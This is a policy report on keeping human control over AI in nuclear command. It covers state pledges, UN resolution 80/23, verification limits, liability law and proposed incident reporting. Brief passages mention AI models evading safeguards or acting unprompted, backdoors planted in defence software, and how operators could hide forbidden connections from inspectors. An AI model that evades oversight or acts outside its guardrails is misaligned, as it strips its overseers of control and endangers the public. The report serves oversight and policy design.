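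Britain had already declared in June 2022 that it would keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. China wrote in a November 2025 white paper that humans must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that the relevant weapons must stay under human control. France's report to the 2026 NPT conference only referred to the joint paper. The conference ended without an agreed final document, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The national reports therefore remain separate statements.

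None of these promises is a treaty, but a public declaration can occasionally bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had obliged itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because its leaders had announced this publicly and meant it as a commitment. A lawyer could try the same argument with the 2022 paper, but would have to show that the three governments intended to bind themselves legally. The United States, Russia, China and France do not accept the court's general jurisdiction, so the court might never hear the argument.

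The two most recent promises are the least clearly defined. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the September meeting. The American account announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, while the Chinese account uses the term "AI". Few engineers would call an AI program that misreads a radar superintelligent, so the two governments could easily disagree about whether the channel covers it.

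VOA reported that the November understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. As Bessent described it, the understanding covers all military decisions but does not name nuclear weapons. Read literally, it would rule out the "completely autonomous systems" that US forces may need, according to the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine. Perhaps the two presidents meant only that a person must set the rules in advance. Without a written text, neither government can hold the other to either reading.

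### Which steps the wordings cover

Biden and Xi promised human control over "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, but that decision is only the last step in the process. China would keep this promise even if AI models reported an American launch, rated the report as reliable and drafted a plan for retaliation, as long as Xi gave the order.

The 2022 paper would cover much more of this sequence. Reporting a launch and rating the report are surely critical to informing the decision, so under that wording a human should control and take part in both. The paper also covers "executing" the decision, which includes carrying the order to the crews. But each government judges for itself which actions are critical. The paper also does not specify how much involvement is enough, so an officer who approves 40 detections in a minute would count as involved.

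The US wording of May 2026 still mentions informing the president but drops the phrase "all actions critical to" informing him, so having a single analyst read the briefing before it reaches him might be enough to comply. The Arms Control Association treats the new wording as a reaffirmation of the old policy, and the change may just be loose drafting. Unlike the Senate committee's launch ban, the new wording covers decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it. A few weeks later, Trump replaced the 2024 guidance that had imposed the broader rule on US agencies. Unless his memo contains a similar rule, the United States has now said more about human control to other governments than to its own officials.

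Russia's "decisive role" would be compatible with extensive automation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders, and Russian commanders have said it is still in service. By most accounts, its sensors look for signs of a nuclear attack, and a few officers in a bunker then take the final step. Russia could fairly call human judgment decisive in such a system, though the officers might know almost nothing beyond the sensor readings.

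China's phrase has a different weakness, because a person can bear ultimate responsibility for what a machine did without having controlled the machine. Pakistan endorsed the broad wording at the 2024 summit, but in its own statement it asked other nuclear states to endorse "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which is closer to the narrow version. Russia opposes including the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it.

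### Resolution 80/23

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to set one rule for all states. Its resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control* (2025), "demands" that human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems continue, whether or not those systems use AI. This is broader than either earlier wording because it applies to the systems as a whole. The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asked them to tell other governments voluntarily how they put this into practice, "without prejudice to national security".

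The Assembly cannot bind its members on such matters, so the word "demands" has no legal force. Mexico, which wrote the text, assured other delegations that the text would create no new process or mechanism. Egypt voted for it but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its ambition during the negotiations. Egypt also regretted that the nuclear-armed states had "still elected to turn their back".

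The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026), so no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution.

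The United States, Britain and France gave their reasons jointly in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). They objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, and they repeated their own 2022 pledge. The complaint has some basis, because the resolution mentions what AI could do for disarmament but not what it could do for early warning. But it was a weak reason to vote no. Australia made much the same complaint and voted in favour, and Japan, which also wanted more balance between risks and opportunities, abstained.

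Russia called the resolution premature, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). It argued that states share no definition of AI or human control, so they could interpret any commitment differently, and that the countries with nuclear weapons should discuss the subject first. India raised a similar objection in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate affirmed that humans would decide on nuclear use, but said that the concepts needed more work, that AI might improve nuclear command, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

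Mennesson and Harjani report that China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear powers. They write that Pakistan thought the resolution ignored both risks outside nuclear command systems and differences in how countries run those systems and how much they disclose. In another statement that year, Pakistan had warned that AI could speed up decisions "beyond human control".

Russia's point about definitions is the strongest of these objections, and even some of the resolution's supporters partly agreed with it. Switzerland voted yes but complained that the text did not address what ensuring human control means for nuclear weapons in particular. Somebody has to start work on the definitions, though. Russia wants the nuclear powers to do it among themselves, but in July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major ones about how to put the principle into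 practice. The resolution at least put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

### Why software is harder to check than missiles

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia shows how governments can verify limits on weapons that are large and fairly few. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. The two governments exchanged data on their missiles, bombers and bases twice a year, and notified each other of changes in between. Every missile had its own identifying number. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. Covers hid the warheads' design, so the inspectors learned the number and little else. Between inspections, each side monitored the other's bases by satellite, and the treaty forbade interference with the satellites.

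Inspectors can work only while both governments let them in. The pandemic halted New START inspections in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so verification had already failed when the treaty expired in February 2026. Nothing has replaced the treaty.

Cheating on a missile treaty is also risky in a way that cheating with software is not, because a country has to alter many missiles to gain much, and each one adds to the risk of getting caught. If a country secretly puts extra warheads on 40 of its 400 missiles, inspectors who pick ten missiles at random have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 40 (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

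A government could break a promise about AI with a single forbidden connection. US nuclear command has over 200 components. If foreign inspectors could examine 18 of them each year, they would have at most a 9 per cent chance of examining the one with the connection, and they would still have to recognise it. The operators could also remove the connection before the visit and restore it the same day. Changing the warheads on a missile takes a crew, special vehicles and several hours, and a satellite may see it. Loading a different model onto a server takes only minutes, and a data centre that plans nuclear strikes looks the same from orbit as one that processes salaries.

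Human control depends on what the operators do, so an inspector could not confirm it by examining the software alone. Two warning centres could run identical programs while an officer at one compares every alert with the radar and an officer at the other always presses "approve". To tell them apart, an inspector would have to watch the crews on an ordinary night, but a foreign inspector's presence would make the night unusual and could change how the crews behave.

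Secrecy also makes verification difficult. A thorough inspector would need to know how a warning travels, how long each step takes and which machines the system cannot do without, and an enemy could use the same information to plan a cyberattack. The Pentagon also plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. Inspecting one would therefore expose part of the other, and governments would find it hard to agree on where the nuclear system ends.

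Perry World House thinks people overstate some of the obstacles to an agreement. AI changes quickly, but armed forces adopt it slowly, so rules agreed now could stay relevant for years. Companies also supply much military AI, and their standards and testing methods are partly public, so negotiators can refer to them without revealing a classified programme. This is a good answer to the claim that the technology moves too fast for diplomacy, but it does not help an inspector find out what a particular warning centre is running.

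### What governments could show each other

**Declarations** are the easiest proposal, and resolution 80/23 calls for them. A useful declaration would be more specific than anything in the table. For example, a government could announce that no launch warning reaches its leader until two kinds of sensor and a duty officer have confirmed it. The announcement would not show that the officer checks, but the country's legislators and military lawyers could ask about it. An enemy would also learn from it that blinding one kind of sensor might delay the warning.

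Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same term for different degrees of automation. He and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution take part in a US-Chinese expert dialogue that has run since 2019, and AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their proposals. Sisson suggests that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. The victim might detect such an attack, unlike most breaches of these promises, but could struggle to tell whether a human had ordered it. Neither government has publicly endorsed the experts' ideas.

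**Incident notification** would help with that uncertainty. Jiang proposes a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Such a call might have been useful in spring 2026. War on the Rocks mentions that, during the US operation against Iran, a false AI-generated intelligence report reportedly almost "started a war" between the United States and China.

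Hotlines have worked before. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it to avoid miscalculation during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. But Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, notes that Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. A warning centre has only minutes to act, but Freeman writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

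A notification would show only what the caller claims. A government could describe a deliberate attack as a malfunction, and an honest one might not yet know that its own software was responsible. A government that reports a malfunction would also be admitting that it uses AI in that system and that the AI can fail in a particular way. Governments may accept this to avoid war, but they have little reason to report the near misses from which both sides could learn most. If the new US-China channel is to cover near misses, the two sides could agree to report only the type of failure, not the system involved.

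**Demonstrations** would let a rival see human control in operation. The host could feed a simulated false alarm into a copy of its warning software while foreign officers watched. The software would report an attack, the duty officer would reject the report, and the observers could confirm that nothing went any further. This would show them that the system can stop when a person tells it to, but not whether the host uses the same version every day or whether the officer would be as calm in a real crisis. Under New START, each side similarly exhibited new types of missile to the other's inspectors, but software is easier than a missile to change quickly and without detection.

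The host could reveal less by using invented data and a screen unlike the real one, but each change would make the demonstration less convincing. Observers might still learn how long a crew takes to reject an alarm, which would help an attacker.

**Inspection of physical separation** comes closest to the New START method because inspectors examine objects. The inspected government would show that no cable or radio link runs from its AI computers to the terminals that send launch orders, and that a person has to carry or type the order across the gap. Inspectors could trace the wiring at a site chosen at short notice. Covers could hide everything except the connections, as they hid warhead designs under New START.

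A successful inspection would show that this terminal, on that day, could not receive an order directly from an AI system. A second terminal might exist elsewhere. Technicians could also run a new cable afterwards, though rewiring a launch centre takes more work than changing a program, and more people would know about it. But even with covers, inspectors would learn where the terminals are and roughly how they connect, which is among the most closely guarded information a nuclear power has. Countries with few launch centres would reveal more than countries with many.

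The gap between the computers would also leave one of the main dangers in place. If an AI model writes a false briefing and the president believes it, a person will still carry the president's order across the gap. Inspectors could therefore gather some evidence about the narrow promise, that a machine will not make the decision itself, but almost none about the broad promise, that humans control the information behind the decision.

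### Are unverified promises worth having?

War on the Rocks classifies the US-China arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, unenforced steps to make rivals less secretive and help them communicate. It argues that there is little appetite for new arms control treaties, so the realistic comparison is with having no arrangement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to measures of this kind when they trusted each other very little, including a 1972 agreement to reduce the risk of crises at sea.

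Sceptics reply that governments can break such promises without penalty. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement of this type. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. In the debate on resolution 80/23, India described voluntary pauses in making bomb material as "voluntary, reversible, and not verifiable", which is also true of its own promise about AI. It said it would prefer a treaty to such pauses.

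Still, a promise does not need much enforcement if the government has its own reasons to keep it. A leader who let software start a nuclear war would give up the most important power of the office and probably lose the country as well, whatever the other side had done about its own software. The main exception is a state that wants to make a threat more believable by automating it, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe. To deter its enemies, that state would have to tell them about the automation, so it would be breaking its promise openly.

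Governments have a much stronger temptation to cheat on the broad promise. A government that lets AI assess warnings and draft options may get an answer in two minutes instead of 20, and it will suspect its rivals of doing the same. A government could also break the promise gradually through ordinary software upgrades, without any official deciding to do so. The narrow promise is therefore fairly credible, but most governments would probably behave the same way without it. The broad promise could change what they do, but nobody can check whether they keep it.

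A promise that nobody can check may also do some harm. If American planners believed that careful officers review every Chinese warning, they might risk a missile test or cyber operation they would otherwise avoid. A government should probably still seek pledges from its rivals about their warning systems, but plan as if those pledges were false.

Governments seem to take the wording seriously. Mennesson and Harjani infer from the votes against resolution 80/23 that the nuclear powers feared even a non-binding text could create expectations about their behaviour. Several of them may simply have disliked a text that other countries had written, but they would probably not have issued a joint explanation if the wording didn't matter to them.

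Rivals can at least observe when a government changes a published pledge, and War on the Rocks argues that a departure from shared expectations can serve as an early warning. In October 2025 the United States still joined Britain and France in promising human control over "all actions critical to informing" a nuclear decision. By May 2026 a US report had dropped the words "all actions critical to". Chinese diplomats could use the new dialogue to ask why.

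## Who could be held liable after a catastrophe

Someone who expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it, even if nobody can check their promises. Damages for breach of contract would not help much because they go to the other party to the contract, so victims would have to sue in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongful harm whether or not they have a contract with whoever caused it. US law gives the government and its contractors strong defences against such claims.

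### The helicopter hatch and the contractor defence

The main defence for suppliers comes from the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia during a training exercise. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but could not get out and drowned. His father sued Sikorsky, which had built the helicopter, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

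The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that the supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions are met:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Congress does not let people sue the government over its officials' discretionary decisions. The Supreme Court counted the choice of a weapon's design as one of these decisions because it can involve trading safety for combat effectiveness. If victims could sue the supplier over the same choice, suppliers would pass the cost on to the government through higher prices. The third condition exists because a supplier could otherwise keep quiet about a risk to protect its contract. The Court sent the case back because the appeals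 court might have decided a factual question that belonged to the jury.

The Court gave two examples of the defence's limits. If an official orders helicopters from stock by model number, the government has made no real decision about the hatch, and the manufacturer can be sued. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer generally still has to include the safety features that state law requires.

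### Would the defence cover an AI model?

A model that the Pentagon buys off the shelf is like the stock helicopter, so its supplier would struggle to argue that the Pentagon had designed any fault in it.

A custom model is harder to classify. Suppose the Pentagon orders a model that ranks possible missile launches with 99 per cent accuracy, and the model mistakes reflected sunlight for an attack. The Pentagon has specified a result, as with the air conditioner, but left the training to the supplier. Nobody specifies the billions of parameters that determine how a model behaves, so the first condition may rarely be met for this kind of error.

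It would be easier to meet if the Pentagon had asked for the feature that caused the harm. If the Pentagon ordered a model with "minimal refusal rates", the phrase in the disputed OpenAI document, and the model helped plan a strike that an ordinary version would have refused to plan, the supplier could say it had delivered what the customer wanted. The supplier would still need to have warned the Pentagon, and a general notice that AI makes mistakes might not be enough if the supplier's own tests had shown that the model often misread a particular kind of sensor data.

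The third condition covers only dangers the supplier knows about. It rewards a supplier for disclosing bad test results but not for running more tests, since a company that never looked for faults would have nothing to disclose.

### When contractors have had to answer in court

Some federal appeals courts gave contractors in war zones much broader protection until the Supreme Court ended this in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016, an Afghan who worked for a Fluor subcontractor and secretly for the Taliban blew himself up at Bagram Airfield, a US base. He killed five people and injured 17, including a soldier, Winston Hencely. He had built the bomb on the base with tools he did not need for his job. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because the company had not supervised him as its contract required.

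The Court ruled 6–3 that Hencely could sue. It said *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do "the very thing" the lawsuit is about, and Fluor had done the opposite of what the Army told it to do. An AI supplier that promised in its contract to run a safety filter and then let the filter lapse would be in much the same position as Fluor. But if officers decided to rely on the model in a way the supplier had advised against, that decision would be the military's, and a suit against the supplier would probably fail.

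The three dissenting justices worried that such cases would force the military to hand over sensitive documents and make service members testify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026). The problem would be much worse in a case about nuclear command. The government can refuse to produce evidence that contains state secrets, which can end a case before trial. Congress could also reverse the ruling, and it has already protected contractors in the atomic weapons testing programme from lawsuits.

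An older case more closely resembles a false missile warning. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and companies that helped build Aegis, the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992 because the shooting was a combat activity. After *Hencely*, the companies would find it harder to win on that ground alone, but the relatives would still have to identify a fault that the Navy had not ordered.

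The litigation against CACI, which supplied interrogators to the US military at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, shows that a plaintiff can win at trial and still get nothing. Three Iraqis sued in 2008 over their torture there in 2003 and 2004. According to Common Dreams' *'Correct This Injustice'*, a 2004 Army investigation found that CACI employees took part in abuse and encouraged it, though the company denies any wrongdoing. A first jury could not agree on a verdict, but in November 2024 a second awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, a total of $42 million (Fortune, 2024).

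The Fourth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, upheld the verdict on 12 March. But the men had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims under international law. In June, in a case about Cisco, the Supreme Court ruled that judges may not create new claims under that statute. It allowed claims for only three offences, all familiar in the 18th century: piracy, violating a safe conduct and infringing the rights of ambassadors. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), the plaintiffs argued that CACI's conduct corresponded to piracy because it had acted cruelly, for profit and beyond any foreign government's jurisdiction.

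On 28 August, in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), the Fourth Circuit reversed the judgment and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case. The Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents the plaintiffs, reports in *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026) that they asked the Supreme Court on 30 November to restore the verdict.

| Case | What the plaintiffs blamed | Had the government ordered it? | Result so far |
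|---|---|---|---|
| *Boyle* | A hatch that opened outwards | It was in the specifications | Supplier can use the contractor defence |
| *Hencely* | Poor supervision of a worker | No, the Army required supervision | Federal law does not block the suit |
| *Al Shimari* | Conspiracy to torture | Did not decide the appeal | $42 million verdict reversed |

CACI escaped liability because the law the plaintiffs relied on no longer gave them a right to sue, not because the company had followed orders. Foreign victims of an AI failure would face the same obstacle and would have to try an ordinary negligence claim under state or foreign law instead.

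### Government immunity and promises to pay

Suing the government is even harder. Under sovereign immunity, people can sue the United States only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims but excludes claims over discretionary decisions, wartime combat and injuries in foreign countries. The courts have added the *Feres* doctrine, named after a 1950 case, which bars service members' claims against the government for injuries connected with their service. The doctrine does not cover the government's suppliers, which is why Boyle's father sued Sikorsky.

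Suppose a false warning leads the president to launch missiles at China, and China retaliates. Victims' families would probably lose if they sued the US government. *Feres* would block a claim by the family of an airman killed at a US base. A civilian's family in Omaha would be challenging a discretionary decision about war, and a family in Beijing would be claiming for an injury abroad.

The government can also agree to cover a supplier's losses, which is called indemnity. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the Pentagon and some other agencies do this for "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks when doing so would help national defence. The cover applies to losses above the supplier's insurance and can exceed the money Congress has set aside. It does not apply if the company's senior managers caused the loss through wilful misconduct or bad faith. Suppliers of missiles and nuclear-powered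 ships have received such indemnities, but no AI supplier is publicly known to have one.

A supplier that seeks reimbursement only after the harm is in a weaker position. CACI tried to make the government pay the Abu Ghraib verdict, but the appeals court held in March that sovereign immunity barred the claim, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's summary, *Tort- Government contractor liable for abuses at Abu Ghraib* (2026). The court reversed the verdict in August, leaving nothing to reimburse.

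Indemnity helps victims, who can collect from the Treasury when a company runs out of money. It also makes companies willing to do dangerous work that the country needs. But a company with full indemnity has little financial reason to spend more on safety.

### What Price-Anderson offers

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with a similar problem in civilian nuclear power, where accidents are rare but could cost more than any operator can pay. The operator of each large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator contributes to a pool, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a small surcharge. Together, the insurance and the pool provide about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, though Congress has promised to consider what further compensation is needed.

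Under this system, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. But the pool has never had to pay out, so nobody knows how well it would work after a much larger accident.

It is much less clear that the act has made reactors safer. Pooling gives each operator a reason to care about the others' mistakes, and the insurers inspect plants. After Three Mile Island the operators also set up a joint institute to evaluate each other's reactors. But federal regulators were tightening their rules at the same time, and the operators had other reasons to fear a second accident, so the effect of the insurance is hard to isolate. The cap probably gives operators less reason to prevent the worst accidents, because it protects them from the costs.

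AI suppliers could fund a similar pool. If nine companies each promised $5 billion, victims would have $45 billion, which would be ample if a faulty model caused the loss of an airliner but would cover less than half of one per cent of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Price-Anderson would not cover a nuclear war, since it excludes claims arising from an act of war.

A separate part of the act covers the Energy Department's contractors, including those that build warheads. The government indemnifies them but can fine them for breaking nuclear safety rules. That combination seems a better model for military AI than the reactor pool, because the fines do not depend on an accident.

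### The arithmetic of deterrence

Even without a cap or an indemnity, a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a supplier's model creates a one-in-100,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss is

0.00001 × $10 trillion = $100 million a year.

A firm worth $900 billion can lose at most its own value, so it faces an expected loss of only

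0.00001 × $900 billion = $9 million a year.

The other $91 million falls on everyone else. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would be well worth it for society, but the firm would lose $41 million a year by paying for it.

The firm's share shrinks further under more realistic assumptions, again with invented figures apart from the cap.

| Situation | Firm's expected yearly loss |
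|---|---|
| Worth $900 billion, certain to be held liable | $9 million |
| Worth $900 billion, one-in-ten chance of being held liable | $900,000 |
| Worth $900 billion, liability capped at $16 billion | $160,000 |
| Worth $10 billion, certain to be held liable | $100,000 |
| Full indemnity | $0 |

The table also applies only if somebody can sue. After a nuclear exchange, there may be no court to sue in, and the company's assets, the insurers, the records and many of the plaintiffs could be gone too. Executives would already have reasons to fear a nuclear war that matter far more to them than a lawsuit. Liability could have given them a reason to spend money on a risk that seems remote, but it adds very little for the largest catastrophes.

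### Commanders and states

Individuals can be prosecuted regardless of how much money their employer has. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty if subordinates commit war crimes that the commander knew about, or should have known about, and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Software cannot commit one, and a crew that launched missiles because of a false warning might not have committed one if it honestly believed it was retaliating. Prosecutors could charge the commander for his own conduct, but most war crimes require intent or knowledge, which carelessness in buying software does not establish.

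Only two of the nine nuclear-armed states, Britain and France, belong to the International Criminal Court. The court can sometimes try other countries' citizens for crimes on a member's territory, but it would first need them in custody. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that presidents cannot be prosecuted for exercising their core constitutional powers. Ordering a nuclear launch would probably qualify, so the president, who alone can give that order, may be the hardest person to punish.

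Officials below the president can at least lose their jobs. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the Air Force's civilian head and its top general after the Minot flight and the mistaken shipment of missile fuses to Taiwan, although nobody had died in either incident. An officer deciding whether to approve a warning tool probably worries more about being dismissed than about the small chance of a war crimes trial.

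International law also holds a state responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and requires it to make full reparation for breaking its obligations. The state could not avoid this by blaming an AI model that its forces had chosen to use. The duty is hard to enforce, however, because most nuclear powers do not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Iran did sue the United States there over the airliner. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

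States also have some duties before they use a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires members to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. The United States, India, Pakistan and Israel have not joined the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Britain and France joined on the understanding that the protocol's new rules do not apply to nuclear weapons. Each state conducts its own reviews and need not publish them. A state could argue that software for ranking missile warnings is not a weapon. If the software is reviewed and then updated, the review may not describe the model in use.

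### Penalties that do not wait for harm

Penalties for smaller breaches avoid the main problem in the deterrence calculation, because the firm can afford to pay them and the courts still exist to enforce them. If a serious breach, such as a faked test report, came to light at the firm once every ten years, a $1 billion penalty each time would cost it an average of $100 million a year, as much as the expected annual harm from the catastrophe. The penalty would have to apply to breaches that raise the risk of catastrophe, because otherwise the firm would just improve its paperwork without making its systems safer.

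**Penalties for false certification** already exist. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly lies to get paid owes three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each false claim. A supplier with a $200 million contract could owe about $600 million if it falsely certified that a model had passed its safety tests and the model proved worthless. Even with a one-in-ten chance of being caught, its expected loss would be $60 million, far more than the expected loss of $9 million a year from the catastrophe. However, if the Pentagon knew about the failed tests and kept paying, the supplier could argue that the lie made no difference.

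The act does not punish officials who certify a system dishonestly. If a law like Gillibrand's required the certificate, they could be prosecuted for making a false statement to Congress, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would decide whether to prosecute.

**Whistleblower protection** makes detection more likely. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Another law forbids defence contractors to punish employees who tell Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public safety. Covering dangers to safety matters because a reckless use of AI may be legal under an "any lawful use" term. But this law has an exception for intelligence agencies, and an employee who knows classified details can give them only to someone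 cleared to receive them. Mandatory reporting would make detection depend less on one person's courage.

Insurers could require suppliers to keep logs, test each update and let an outside engineer examine the results. An insurer that expects to pay for failures has a reason to check that suppliers comply. However, ordinary policies usually exclude war and nuclear damage, so the premium would reflect smaller accidents. Insurance might still help prevent a catastrophe if the same fault could cause both a small accident and a catastrophic one. An insurer would also need access to classified systems to see how the product works in use before setting a price.

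Injunctions, court orders to do or stop doing something, are the most direct remedy. Judge Lin granted Anthropic a temporary one while its case was pending. But Anthropic could point to lost contracts, and it was not asking her to stop a military operation, which courts are much more cautious about doing. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted limits that lower courts had set to protect whales from sonar used in Navy training, largely because senior officers said the limits would harm readiness. Someone who wanted to stop the Pentagon from using AI in a warning centre would first have to prove that the software was there.

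## Testing, incident reporting and oversight of military AI

A plaintiff might never prove that a warning centre uses AI, but testers, inspectors and members of Congress could find out. Whether they could prevent a catastrophe depends on what they see, how soon they see it, and whether they can stop the software. The defence act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses and to set up a committee of senior officials on the risks of advanced AI, according to LawAI. Most stronger checks were still proposals in early December 2026.

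### What suppliers would have to tell the Pentagon

On 29 September 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) explains that the bill would cover only companies that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, or that use a model from a company that has.

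The bill would therefore cover a contractor that built a $100 million warning tool on OpenAI's model, but not a small firm that trained its own model or any firm with $90 million of contracts, even if the software ranked possible missile launches. A threshold based on money is easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a use is.

| When | What the supplier would report |
|---|---|
| With each bid | Its security measures, who has access to its models, past security incidents, and past cases of models evading safeguards or acting unprompted |
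| At least every 90 days | A certificate that this information is still accurate and complete |
| Within 72 hours of discovery | National security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights |
| Within seven days of finding that a problem is material | Serious flaws in a model, or worrying behaviour |

The Pentagon would have seven days to forward a 72-hour report to the armed services committees, so Congress could learn of a theft within ten days of its discovery. A supplier that lied in its certificates could also face the penalties for false claims.

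Banks is mainly worried about spies. In October he wrote to Hegseth that a malicious employee could steal a model or plant a backdoor in a defence system, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. He cited a former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage in January. A backdoor in warning software could contribute to a catastrophe, and the supplier is most likely to notice a suspicious change to its code.

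The supplier is much less likely to notice a model misbehaving in military use. Anthropic testified that it could not see what users of Claude Gov typed. A company in that position would report what it found in its own tests and among its civilian customers, but it could report problems on the classified network only if the Pentagon told it about them. The seven-day deadline also starts only when the supplier concludes that a problem is material, which gives the supplier a reason to delay that conclusion.

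As Vincent describes it, the bill would give the Pentagon information but would not require it to act. The Pentagon can already stop using a model that worries it, and the bill would not give anyone else the power to make it stop.

These duties could become law as part of the annual defence act. The U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which also contains the launch ban, has a section on "insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors". Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* reports that Banks worked on a provision of this kind. In the House, Representative Ronny Jackson proposed a weaker version. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) has no minimum contract value, so it would also cover small suppliers, but it offers them only explicitly voluntary guidance.

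### Who reports the Pentagon's own breaches?

Under the Banks-Gillibrand bill, suppliers would report to the Pentagon, but the Pentagon would not have to tell a supplier if an officer used its model for something the contract prohibited. The supplier might therefore not know about the misuse and have nothing to report.

The House's defence bill comes closer to covering this case. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a subcommittee text from May, would create one programme for AI incidents across the whole Pentagon. The full committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June with the programme in it, MeriTalk reported. Staff would have to report promptly when an AI system:

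- causes unintended harm to operations, safety or security;
- operates outside "approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails";
- becomes materially less reliable in real or realistic conditions; or
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

The last of these covers near misses, which matter most for nuclear warning because nobody can afford to learn from the real accident.

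All four items describe what the system does. If an officer asks a model for a list of targets when the contract rules out targeting, the officer has misused a system that worked correctly. The reference to legal guardrails might cover this misuse, but the Pentagon approves the guardrails and could decide that they don't include a supplier's contract terms.

Under the House programme, service members, civilian staff and contractors at every level could report incidents in good faith. The Pentagon could not punish them "on the basis of that report alone", but a superior could still do so by citing a second reason. Civil aviation handles this problem better because American pilots have, since 1976, sent confidential safety reports to NASA, which does not license or discipline them. The House programme would send reports to an official inside the Pentagon.

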